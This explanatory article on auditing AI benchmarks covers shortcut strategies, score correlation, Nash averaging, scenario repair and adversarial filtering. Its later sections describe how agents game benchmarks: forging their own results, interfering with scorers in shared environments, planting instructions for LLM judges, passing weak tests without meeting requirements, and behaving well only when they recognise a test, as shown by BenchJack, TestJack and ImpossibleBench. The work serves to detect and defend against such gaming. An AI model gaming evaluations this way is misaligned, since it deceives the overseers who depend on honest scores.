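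The 78.5% is probably too high. The R² in the selection rule comes from a regression tested on the same models it was fitted to, and by the end only 27 models have all the scores it needs. For example, eight other benchmarks predict RoboSpatial with an R² of 0.816 in the selection rule, but all 11 others predict it with a held-out R² of only 0.351. Using the held-out R² for the last eight benchmarks reduces the first four's share to about 66%. This figure is rough because the two R² columns come from different kinds of regression.

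The Gini coefficient, g, also favours benchmarks with low average scores. The researchers wanted to penalise benchmarks near their ceiling, but using g also penalises multiple-choice tests, where guessing raises every model's score. Two models that score 40 and 60 have a g of 0.1. If guessing accounts for 25 points of each score, subtracting those points leaves 15 and 35, and g doubles to 0.2. Ten of the 12 benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the two that aren't have the highest values of g. Correcting for chance before calculating g would make the comparison fairer.

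### Correlation without a shared shortcut

Scores on two benchmarks may correlate because strong models are good at both. In the physical-AI audit, the first component captures 55.2% of the variation in scores, and all 12 benchmarks count positively towards it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis of a much broader collection of benchmarks, also found a first component that captured about half of the variation. If most benchmarks share a general factor like this, a high correlation between two of them is poor evidence that the same shortcut works on both.

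The size of the factor depends heavily on which models are compared. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component of scores on four benchmarks captured 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. Because the later group is so small, the drop may be due to chance.

A general factor could reflect a single ability, but as Krakauer points out, it could also come from overlapping training data or from later models being better at everything. Epoch AI describes a "deep" possibility, in which a single ability improves performance on all kinds of tasks, and a "contingent" one, in which the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. It sees slight evidence for the contingent possibility in a weaker component on which Claude models score highly.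 These models are good at tasks that involve acting on a computer, but less good at vision and advanced mathematics.

In the "contingent" case, scores on two benchmarks are correlated only as long as developers train for both. An auditor can check for this with a model trained on only one of them.

To remove the general factor, the physical-AI researchers collected the same models' scores on nine benchmarks that don't test spatial skills, including tests of reading documents and answering science questions. The first component of these scores had a rank correlation of 0.952 with the first component of the physical suite's scores. The researchers then subtracted the part that the general component predicts from each physical benchmark's scores and compared what was left.

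This step reduced the average size of the correlations from 0.487 to 0.250. The correlation between EmbSpatial and ERQA, a test of planning and reasoning for robots, fell from 0.729 to 0.197. But the correlations within the two near-substitute pairs hardly changed. The correlation was still 0.801 between the pointing benchmarks and 0.784 between EmbSpatial and CV-Bench.

The researchers conclude that each pair measures the same specific ability, but a shared shortcut could produce the same result. Brown and colleagues found shortcuts in CV-Bench by training a text-only model on it. An auditor would have to do the same with EmbSpatial to find out whether it has this problem.

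### Low predictability from noise

A benchmark can also be hard to predict because its scores are unreliable. Suppose each of two tests has a *reliability* of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variation in its scores reflects real differences between models and the rest is random error. The correlation an auditor observes is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

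Even if the two tests measure exactly the same ability, the observed correlation will be only about 0.6. A selection rule that rewards low R² would then favour the noisier test.

The auditor can estimate the size of some kinds of error. RoboSpatial has 350 questions and an average score of 50.5%, so the choice of questions alone gives each model's score a random error of about 2.7 points. The models' scores have a standard deviation of 9.5 points, so this error accounts for about 8% of their variance (2.7²/9.5²). The held-out regression leaves 65% of the variance unexplained, so the limited number of questions is not the main reason that RoboSpatial is hard to predict.

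Other errors could be larger. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* notes that repeated runs of the same test can differ by 1 to 3 points, and changing the harness can shift a score by more than 5 points. The physical-AI researchers took scores from many sources and say they can't separate real differences from noise without repeating the evaluations with different prompts, random seeds and rules for reading the answers.

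The auditor can run every strategy on the candidate scenario several times, split the runs into two halves, and check how well the scores in one half predict the scores in the other. If the prediction is poor, the scores are too noisy for a low R² from the other scenarios to be evidence that the candidate tests something new. More runs will help if the noise comes from chance in the strategies, but if it comes from a vague scoring rule, the rule needs to be rewritten.

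### Duplicates and averages

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example of how adding a near-copy of a task can change a ranking. Three agents take three tasks, and the maintainers then add a minor variant of Task 3.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Variant of Task 3 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 83.75 |
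| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84.75 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 87.5 |

Agent A was first and is now last, although the new task shows almost nothing new about any of them.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which chooses the weights by means of a game. One player picks a mix of agents, **p**, to get the highest expected score, and the other picks a mix of tasks, **q**, to make that score as low as possible. If **S** is the score matrix, with agents as rows and tasks as columns, the players solve

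max over **p**, min over **q**, of **p**ᵀ**Sq**

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. Each agent's rating is its average score across tasks, weighted by **q**. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly.

In the example, Task 1 gets about 70% of the weight and Task 3 about 30%. Agents A and C tie at 85.06, just above Agent B at 85. The variant of Task 3 gets no weight, so adding it does not change the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games. The human player tied for first place with the best programs, which suggests that the plain average had favoured the programs because many of the games suited them.

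In the example, Task 2 also gets no weight, although it isn't a copy of anything. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises Nash averaging for this, since it may judge agents on only a few tasks when many more results are available. It also objects that a method that ignores copies leaves maintainers no way to give an important task extra weight. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) is more favourable to such methods, because they let evaluators include all their data without first removing overlapping tasks.

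The weights can also change suddenly. If Agent B scored 85.1 on the first three tasks instead of 85, all the weight on agents would move from A and C to B. The agents' ratings would barely change, but the method uses the agent weights to rate each task's difficulty. Since the weights depend on which agents are in the matrix, adding or removing an agent can also change which tasks receive weight.

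The protection against duplicates can fail when there is more than one equilibrium. In the refusal suite, the careful reader passes everything, so any mix of scenarios is an equilibrium. The method then weights S1 to S4 equally and gives "always refuse" its average score of 0.75. Removing S2, which duplicates S1, would lower that rating to 0.67, so the duplicate still affects the rating. If the auditor leaves the careful reader out of the matrix, S3 and S4 get half the weight each, S1 and S2 get none, and all three crude strategies score 0.5.

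If a faulty scorer fails every response to a scenario, the player who picks the tasks will put all the weight on that scenario, and every agent will get a rating of zero. The auditor therefore has to check that each scenario can be passed before using this method. A simpler alternative is to average the scores of near-duplicates first and then average the results, as the physical-AI researchers did with their two pairs. The maintainers then decide themselves which scenarios count as duplicates, and they can publish the list.

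## Writing scenarios that defeat a known shortcut

If a shortcut passes a candidate scenario, the maintainers can often repair the scenario instead of dropping it. The writer works out which features of the scenario the shortcut uses and which it ignores. The keyword filter, for example, uses a few words and ignores who wants to do what to whom. The writer then changes the scenario so that the right answer depends on something the shortcut ignores. If the shortcut passes because the scorer gives credit too easily, rewriting the scenario won't help, and the maintainers have to fix the scorer.

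| Method | Shortcuts it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Paired scenarios | Constant answers, keyword rules, answers that ignore part of the input | Some other difference between the two versions gives the answer away |
| Random details | Memorised answers and fixed scripts | The method of solution stays the same |
| Changed rules | Familiar solutions that a system applies without checking | Nobody could have worked out the new rule |
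| Automatic generation | Strategies that handle only a few common kinds of task | Scores fall and nobody can tell why |
| Adversarial filtering | Patterns that are hard to put into words | The test becomes unfair to some models and fills up with broken items |
| Rounds of attack | Strategies that nobody has listed yet | The new tests target one system's weaknesses |

### Paired scenarios

The two scenarios in a pair are the same in everything the shortcut uses, but they have opposite right answers. To make a pair, the writer:

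1. picks a scenario that the shortcut passes,
2. makes the smallest change that reverses the right answer,
3. runs the shortcut on both versions to confirm that it does the same thing each time,
4. gives credit only to systems that get both versions right.

A fixed rule that ignores the changed feature gives the same answer to both versions, so it never passes the pair. A strategy that refuses at random with probability *q* passes with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%. If the maintainers scored the two versions separately, always refusing would still score 50%.

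"Kill a person" and "kill a Python process" defeat a filter that looks for "kill", but a slightly better filter could look for "kill" and "person" together. A pair is harder to beat if both versions use nearly the same words:

- "Sam is trying to get into my account without me noticing. What should I look for?"
- "I'm trying to get into Sam's account without him noticing. What should I look for?"

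Pairs also work against shortcuts that ignore a picture or document. For each CV-Bench question in which the books are the closer object, the maintainers could add a second image in which the books are farther away. A model that reads only the text would then gain nothing from always choosing "books".

The change that makes one version harmful must not introduce other consistent differences between the two. If the harmful version is always longer, a rule based on length will pass every pair. To check for this, the auditor can train a simple predictor on features such as length and see whether it distinguishes the two versions. Each version should also run in a separate session, because a system that gets both at once can guess that the answers differ.

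### Random details and changed rules

A memorised answer or a fixed script works only as long as the details stay the same. The scenario writer lists the details the shortcut depends on, such as names, order numbers, dates and starting positions. A program then draws new details for each test and works out the correct answer. Some draws will be harder than others, so every system should get the same set.

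*Δτ-Bench* (2026) does something similar to the tools that agents use. It has 1,588 tasks in 42 domains, and each task comes in six versions with different tools. The first update removes 161 of the original 892 tools, modifies 176 and adds 110. If the update hits tools at random and every modification breaks the script, a script that calls five different tools has about a 9% chance of surviving the first update. After five updates there are 890 tools, almost as many as at the start, so the number of tools to choose from doesn't make the later versions harder.

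The MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues suggests that new details don't stop a system that has learned the template. The writer can instead change a rule and keep the rest of the scenario. For example, the do-nothing agent passes when a τ-bench customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket. In a new version, the airline's policy could allow changes for a fee, and the agent would have to find this rule and make the change.

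The auditor then reruns the old solution and a positive control, giving both access to the same policy. If the new rule is missing from the policy, the scenario only tests whether the agent can guess the rule.

### Generating harder tasks automatically

*A Matter of TASTE*, published in May 2026, extends τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In τ²-bench, agents help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Benchmark writers usually start with a customer's story and then work out which tools the agent has to call, which often produces the same few sequences of calls. The 50 original airline tasks need only 30 different sequences.

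The researchers reverse the order and start with the sequences:

1. A simple statistical model proposes sequences of tool calls, choosing each tool according to the two before it.
2. A language model judges whether each sequence could occur in a realistic conversation, and the statistical model updates its counts.
3. After 3,000 attempts, the program draws 2,000 different sequences, groups similar ones together and picks the most central sequence from each group.
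4. A language model writes a customer's story and database records to fit each chosen sequence.
5. An agent tries the task with the help of a list of the right calls, with some details hidden. If it fails, the program repairs or replaces the task.
6. A language model makes the task harder without changing the right calls, and the agent checks it again.

In the first step, the probability of choosing a tool is proportional to

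(S⁺ / S⁻)ᵀ

Here S⁺ is how often the tool follows the same two tools in plausible sequences, S⁻ is how often it does so in implausible ones, and T sets how strongly the model favours high ratios. For example, changing a reservation straight after cancelling it gets a low ratio. The judge accepted 86.7% of the trained model's sequences but only 6.7% of sequences of randomly chosen tools.

To group the sequences, the program counts the changes needed to turn one into another. Replacing a direct-flight search with a one-stop search counts as 0.33 of a change, while adding or removing a call counts as 1. Two sequences that differ only in the kind of flight search therefore tend to end up in the same group.

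The last step makes the customer vague, mistaken or pushy, and adds misleading records to the database. In the original version of one airline task, the customer gives the booking number and the right credit card. In the harder version, he has two similar bookings, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file, and demands $150 in compensation instead of $50. The 278 new tasks cost $725 in total to make.

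#### Whether the fall comes from diversity, difficulty or errors

The researchers report that Google's Gemini-3-Flash fell from 0.82–0.94 on the original tasks to 0.28–0.61 on the new ones. These ranges mix two measures. The 0.28 is the share of airline tasks that the agent completed in all three of its attempts, and the matching figure for the original tasks is 0.68. The first range also leaves out a score of 0.72. Success rates for single attempts fell from 0.72–0.94 to 0.34–0.61:

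| Tasks | Model playing the customer | Original | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Retail | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Telecom | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Telecom | GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The new tasks also separate some models better. With Gemini-3-Flash playing the customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3-Flash both scored 0.72 on the original airline tasks. On the new ones, Claude scored 0.64 and Gemini 0.34.

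The new tasks are more diverse. The researchers divided the number of distinct runs of two to six consecutive calls by the total number of such runs. For the airline tasks, this share rose from 0.37 to 0.78. They also report that the average distance between two airline sequences rose by 124%, but this is weaker evidence because the sequences became four times as long, and longer sequences can differ in more places.

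However, diversity alone doesn't seem to lower scores much. The researchers also tried their method on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday apps. They scored the agents on tasks with new sequences both before and after making them harder:

| Agent | Original tasks (%) | New sequences (%) | New sequences, made harder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 | 86 | 56 |
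| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0 | 84 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2 | 84 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7 | 84 | 54 |

With new sequences alone, three of the four agents scored higher than on the original tasks, and all four agents' scores were almost indistinguishable. The comparison with the original tasks is rough because it uses only 24 of them and one run per agent. New sequences might matter more when the instructions are vague. To test this, the researchers would also have to make the original tasks' instructions equally vague.

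On τ²-bench, making the airline and retail tasks harder lowered success rates by 36–55% when a Gemini model rewrote them and by 16–37% when GPT-5.2 did. The researchers chose Gemini because its rewrites lowered success rates more, so the size of the drop partly reflects that choice. Success rates were also 13 to 20 percentage points lower on long sequences than on short ones.

Errors in the tasks probably explain less of the fall. The researchers read the 15 new tasks that no tested agent solved and judged them all valid. They didn't report a similar check of the tasks that agents solve only occasionally, which could contain errors.

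The agent that checks the tasks is also less reliable than its 97% score suggests. That score is the share of tasks it accepted that were valid, measured on a set of 86 older retail tasks. Only nine of the 86 were invalid, and the percentages imply that the agent accepted two of those nine. If half of the generated tasks were invalid and it made mistakes at the same rates, only about 79% of the tasks it accepted would be valid.

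Most of the fall therefore seems to come from difficult customers, misleading records and longer tasks. The results don't show whether the new tasks defeat any particular shortcut, because all the agents in the main comparison were language models. An auditor would still have to run the do-nothing agent and the other reference strategies on the new tasks.

### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering means keeping only the items that a chosen reference model fails. It can remove shortcuts that nobody has managed to describe. A well-known version, AFLite, has four steps:

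1. A language model, called the adversary, turns each item into a list of numbers.
2. Many simple classifiers train on these numbers, each using a different random part of the data, and predict the answers to other items.
3. The program removes the items that most of the classifiers get right.
4. It repeats the process until few items are left to remove.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language tests with 18 different adversaries. One test, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%. Most models scored 80–90% on the full test, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest adversary. Those scores were so close together that a few answers could change a model's rank, and the ranking varied with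 the choice of adversary.

#### Unfairness to the filter model

Filtering especially disadvantaged the model used as the adversary. When Phang and colleagues tested each model on items filtered with the same base model, almost every model fell several places in the ranking, and none rose.

The models in that study are long out of date, but a simple example shows why the problem remains. Suppose models A, B and C each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the maintainers keep only the 100 that A gets wrong. A now scores 0%. B is a close relative of A and makes the same mistake on 60 of the 100, so it scores 40%. If C's mistakes are unrelated to A's, C scores about 90%. The filtered test therefore gives very different scores to three models that do equally well on the full test.

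A recent result weakly supports the same conclusion. *A Matter of TASTE* made the AppWorld tasks harder with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3-Flash as targets. The targets lost 30 and 34 percentage points, while the two DeepSeek models lost 24 and 30. With 50 tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

#### A growing share of broken items

A filter that removes the items a model gets right tends to keep items whose official answers are wrong, because models usually fail those. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are broken in this way, and the model fails all of these but gets 90% of the others right. The filter keeps 98 good items and 20 broken ones, so the broken share rises from 2% to 17%. A better model makes this worse. If it gets 99% of the good items right, the filter keeps only about ten of them, and two-thirds of the remaining test is broken.

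Five people had labelled each MNLI item, and Phang and colleagues found that stronger adversaries left behind more items on which these people disagreed. Some may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled.

A benchmark's hardest items can be faulty, as in EDIT-Bench, which tests whether models can change existing code as instructed. In the published results, all 40 models failed the same 15 of its 108 problems, although the problems weren't selected for defeating models. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) examined the instructions, tests and 12 leading models' answers for these 15 problems, and traced 11 of the failures to faults in the benchmark. One test treated 5 as the sum of 1², 1², 1² and 2², which is 7, so it rejected correct answers from seven models. Another problem needed a file that the test software never copied to the right folder. In a third, the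 test rejected a recommended way of recording errors because the code didn't contain one exact phrase.

In the other four problems, the models made real mistakes. In one, the best model fixed 83 of 84 style errors but got the last one wrong. Anyone who kept only the problems that every model failed would end up with a test in which 73% of the problems are broken.

The extension of τ²-bench also had 15 tasks that no agent solved, but its developers found no faults in them. One likely reason is that they had an agent with hints check each task, while EDIT-Bench came without reference solutions. The extension's developers were also judging their own tasks, whereas Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined someone else's.

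#### How reliable automated audits are

Reading every item takes a lot of expert time, so some researchers use AI agents to look for faults. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major faults, which no amount of expertise could overcome, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate ranged from 13.2% for mathematics benchmarks to 42.2% for safety benchmarks.

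The agent reported major faults in 137 of 500 sampled questions (27.4%) from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The exam's organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer. The fault rate is close to the 25.7% for all science benchmarks in the audit, so this comparison gives little evidence that such adversarial filtering added faults. The agent reported major faults in five of 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, which keeps only questions whose answers independent experts confirmed.

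Wang and colleagues checked the agent in two ways. They reviewed some of its findings by hand to see how many were right, and they measured how many already known faults it found:

| Check | Number of cases | Full match | Full or partial match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major findings from 12 benchmarks that were right | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor findings that were right | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major findings on SWE-bench Verified that were right, with agents' logs | 25 | 92% | 96% |
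| Known faults found in Terminal-Bench 2, with agents' logs | 21 | 67% | 81% |
| Known faults found in BixBench | 24 | 63% | 79% |
| Known faults found in ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 83% | 92% |

The tests on known faults used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues give no separate accuracy for Humanity's Last Exam. If the 73% accuracy applied there, about 100 of the 137 flagged questions would have the fault the agent described. The check covered only 56 findings, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 60% to 83%.

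These results are good enough for deciding which items a person should read first, but not for deleting items automatically, since about a quarter of the major findings were at least partly wrong. An item with a clean result may still be faulty, because the agent missed some known faults in all three benchmarks.

#### Filtering more safely

Phang and colleagues suggest combining several different adversaries, which should be fairer to any one model. They point out that this takes more resources and still selects items that people disagree about.

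In a shortcut audit, the maintainers can avoid much of the trouble by filtering with the shortcut instead of a strong model. In the example above, a shortcut that gets half of the good items right would leave 490 good items and at most 20 broken ones, so no more than 4% of the test would be broken. People should then confirm the answers to the remaining items. If the maintainers use a strong model as the filter, they should leave it and closely related models out of the ranking, or report their scores separately.

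### Rounds of attack

On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, contestants can "hack" another contestant's program by submitting an input that should make it fail. The site checks that the input follows the rules of the problem and compares the program's output with that of the organisers' solution. If the hack succeeds, the input becomes a new test for everyone's programs.

Benchmark maintainers can use the same idea on a shortcut:

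1. They choose the shortcut with the highest score on the suite.
2. Several people write scenarios that they expect the shortcut to fail.
3. The maintainers keep a scenario only if the shortcut fails it and a positive control passes.
4. Someone improves the shortcut as cheaply as possible, for example by adding words to the keyword filter's list.
5. The maintainers repeat the process until cheap improvements no longer give the shortcut a good score.

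The fourth step matters most because, without it, attackers could keep exploiting the same gap, such as one missing word, and produce many scenarios that test almost the same thing. In scenarios with several agents, attackers can also vary the behaviour of the other players.

ANLI, a test in the same format as MNLI, used three rounds of this kind against language models. In the first, people wrote examples to fool BERT-Large. In the next two, they wrote examples to fool RoBERTa-Large, which had also trained on the examples from earlier rounds. Phang and colleagues later tested a range of models that had not trained on ANLI. About half of them did no better than guessing on the first round's examples, and most did no better than guessing on the later rounds, apart from the largest versions of one model family.

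RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance on the later rounds. A model that lacked the ability would score near chance, so the lower score suggests that the examples targeted this model's particular mistakes. This bias against the targeted model matters less when the target is a keyword filter, because no one needs a fair ranking of keyword filters.

Unlike most benchmarks, Codeforces also has a dependable right answer for every new input, because the organisers' solution provides one. When people write new questions in ordinary language, a successful attack may only mean that the question is ambiguous, so someone other than the attacker should answer each question before it enters the suite.

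### A worked repair

Suppose a suite tests whether a customer-service agent follows a shop's rules. A customer wants a refund for a kettle. The shop gives refunds up to 30 days after delivery, and the order record shows that the kettle arrived 45 days ago, so the agent should refuse. The scorer passes any agent that leaves the shop's database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing always passes.

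To repair the scenario, the writer adds a second version in which the customer sends the same message, but the kettle arrived 25 days ago. In this version, the scorer passes the agent only if it refunds the full price to the original card. The agent has to handle both versions correctly to pass the pair.

| Strategy | Original version (score before) | New version | Pair (score after) |
|---|---|---|---|
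| Do nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Refund everyone | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent without access to order records | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Capable agent | 90% | 85% | 77% |
| Program written to follow the rules | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The do-nothing agent was 10 points ahead of the capable agent before the repair and is 77 points behind it now. The agent without access to order records can't distinguish the two versions and refuses at random 80% of the time, so it passes both with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%.

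The writer could reduce this luck by adding two more versions, one on each side of the 30-day limit, and requiring the agent to get all four right. If the success rates stayed the same, the agent without records would fall to about 3% and the capable agent to about 59%. The gap between the two agents would shrink from 61 points to 56, so the simple pair separates them better.

Next, the maintainers invite someone to attack the pair. The attacker notices that the scenario always takes place on 30 September, so the delivery dates are always 16 August and 5 September. A script that refuses refunds for August deliveries and grants all others passes the pair every time without using the 30-day rule.

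The maintainers respond by choosing a random date in the year for each test. The script now passes only when the date falls in the 20 days from 26 September to 15 October, so its score drops from 100% to about 5%. The program that follows the rules still passes every time, and the maintainers add the August script to their list of reference strategies.

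## Shortcuts that pass every scenario at once

The August script in the refund example stopped working once the dates varied, because it relied on one detail of one scenario. Other strategies do not depend on the content of any scenario. A system can make the scorer record a pass no matter what the system did, or it can recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over.

Suppose the refusal suite has a flaw that lets a system write its own result. A strategy that uses this flaw, the *forger*, scores 1 on S1 to S4 and on both candidates. Adding candidate B, the question about killing a Python process, lowers the average scores of the two shortcuts from 0.75 to 0.60 but leaves the forger's at 1.00. The careful reader also scores 1 on every scenario, so the auditor can't use the score matrix to tell it from the forger. Paired scenarios and random details don't lower the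 forger's score either.

The forger also makes the ordinary audit reject every candidate scenario. The audit requires known shortcuts to fail, and the forger passes however often the writer revises the scenario. Only repairing the scorer helps, so the auditor should test the scorer and the harness on their own before looking at any candidates.

### Flaws in the scorer and around it

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of agents gaming benchmarks and sorted the causes into eight classes. Most of the repairs below come from their checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers.

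| Flaw | What goes wrong | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | The agent works in the same place as the scorer and can interfere with it | Run the scorer somewhere the agent can't reach |
| Reachable answers | The reference solution is among the agent's files or online | Remove the files and limit internet access |
| Submissions run as code | The scorer executes text that the agent wrote | Treat the text as data and check its format |
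| Persuadable judge | A language model that grades the answer obeys instructions inside it | Separate the answer clearly from the judge's instructions |
| Weak answer matching | The scorer accepts any reply that contains the right words | Require a near-exact match for short answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task | Run a do-nothing agent on every task |
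| Trust in output the agent controls | The scorer accepts a result that the agent could have produced itself | Recalculate the result independently |
| Unneeded permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires | Grant only the access each task needs |

Flaws that are harmless on their own can be serious in combination. Internet access doesn't help an agent if nothing useful is online, but it does if the maintainers have published the answers.

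SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. The agent's changes and the official tests run in the same container (an isolated software environment), and the scorer accepts the container's results as correct. An agent that can influence those results could pass all 500 problems without reading any of them, even though the problems differ in content.

### BenchJack: looking for exploits before agents do

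Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to search for such flaws automatically. It guides a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, then looks for each of the eight classes of flaw, and finally builds a working exploit and improves it until it passes as many tasks as possible. The exploit must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a real test. This rules out trivial tricks like editing the results afterwards.

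BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten agent benchmarks Wang and colleagues chose, which cover programming, websites, desktop software and other areas. The exploits scored nearly 100% on nine of them without solving a single task. One of the nine was SkillsBench, even though it checks that a reference solution passes every task.

The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit passed every task in one part of the benchmark but fewer than 90% overall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of its tasks. The protection probably came from variety in how the benchmark runs and scores its parts, since varied content did not protect the other nine benchmarks.

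BenchJack reported 219 flaws. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to game. A shared environment and trust in output that the agent controls each contributed to the main exploit on four of the ten benchmarks.

#### What repairs achieved

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when they ran it again. The share of tasks it could pass had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, remained highly exploitable. In the worst cases, the agent and the scorer run in the same process, and no patch to the code can separate them, so the maintainers have to redesign the benchmark.

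Repairs worked well on four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could pass fewer than 10% of their tasks, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. An auditor who only reran the old exploits after the first round would have declared nearly all ten benchmarks repaired.

A result of zero means that BenchJack found no more exploits, but some may remain. Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing, so it may have missed the same things in both roles. A different coding agent, or a person with security experience, would make a better final check.

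A repair can also restore credit for work that the old scorer wrongly failed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the old scorer couldn't install its hidden tests if the agent had edited the same supporting file. The models Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs this way, and none with the repaired scorer.

### TestJack: passes that break the task's requirements

Even a well-isolated scorer can check too little. One SWE-bench Pro task was to make Navidrome, a music server, store the locations of album images in its database. The official test checked only that the program collected the names of image files. A solution by GPT-5.6 Sol passed because it collected the names, even though it never created the database column to store them in.

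This example comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, who built a system to re-examine solutions that benchmarks had already accepted. For each solution, TestJack works as follows:

1. An AI agent splits the instructions into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover.
2. It reads the solution and looks for requirements that the code may break, as well as signs of gaming such as fixed answers to known tests.
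3. It writes a new test for each suspected fault.
4. It keeps a test only if the benchmark's own reference solution passes.
5. A second agent rejects any test that demands something the instructions don't ask for.

If the solution fails any of the remaining tests, TestJack refutes it. TestJack uses the reference solution to guard against tests with wrong expectations, and the instructions to avoid penalising a solution merely for differing from the reference.

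| Benchmark | Accepted solutions | Refuted | Share refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| All five | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

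The overall figure of about one in three depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplies 80% of the refuted solutions. Without it, the share falls to 19%. The corrections can only lower success rates, because TestJack doesn't look for good solutions that the official tests rejected.

A refuted solution may be an ordinary mistake rather than an attempt to cheat. Yao and colleagues make no claim about intent, and a programmer who forgets a requirement gets the same verdict as one who games the tests. Fixed tests miss ordinary mistakes too. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20,375 programs that people had submitted to the contest site AtCoder and its official tests had accepted. A coding agent that saw neither those tests nor the submissions wrote new tests, which exposed 589 faulty programs, or 2.9%. Five agents together found at least 906. People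 checked a sample of 203 findings and overturned none. Contest problems are short and precisely worded, so a much higher rate on long software tasks is unsurprising even without gaming.

#### Precision and recall

Auditing every solution separately is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. This version first compares each task's instructions with its official tests and reference solution, without seeing any submitted solutions. It writes tests for any requirements the official tests miss. It then audits up to three randomly chosen solutions per task and runs every confirmed test on all the other solutions to that task. This cost $4,037, about 15% as much as the full audit.

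The full audit refuted 1,265 solutions and the cheaper version refuted 1,863, with about 916 in common. The cheaper version therefore had a *recall* of 72.4% (the share of the full audit's refutations that it also made) and a *precision* of 49.2% (the share of its own refutations that the full audit also made). Both percentages measure agreement between two versions of TestJack, not agreement with human judgement, so they can't show how accurate the figure of 34.4% is.

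Yao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague instructions. In one DeepSWE task, the instructions mention a setting that shows whether a window is following new text, but don't define its value when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 accepted solutions used one reasonable interpretation and the reference solution used another, so all 30 would have failed a test based on the reference. TestJack calls a requirement ambiguous if the instructions don't state it and most models skip it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks have unclear instructions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may also classify real faults as ambiguity, because models can tend to make the same mistake.

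The cheaper version has a precision of about half, so it is better suited to choosing which solutions a person should read than to correcting a leaderboard. It still finds far more than tests written in advance. SWE-ABS, a system that strengthens a benchmark's tests before seeing any solutions, caught 9.9% of what the full audit caught, at about the same precision.

### ImpossibleBench: tasks that no honest solution can pass

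An ordinary pass doesn't show how the agent achieved it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests so that they contradict the instructions. If the instructions imply that a function should return 2, for example, the changed test requires 3. In another version, two tests require different answers to the same question. The researchers tell the agent not to modify the tests, and to follow the instructions if the tests conflict with them. The pass rate is then a *cheating rate*, ideally 0%.

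A language model made the changes, and some of them left the task solvable. For the tasks from SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues therefore ran the original correct solution and an empty one against the changed tests, and dropped every task where either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one changed answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests.

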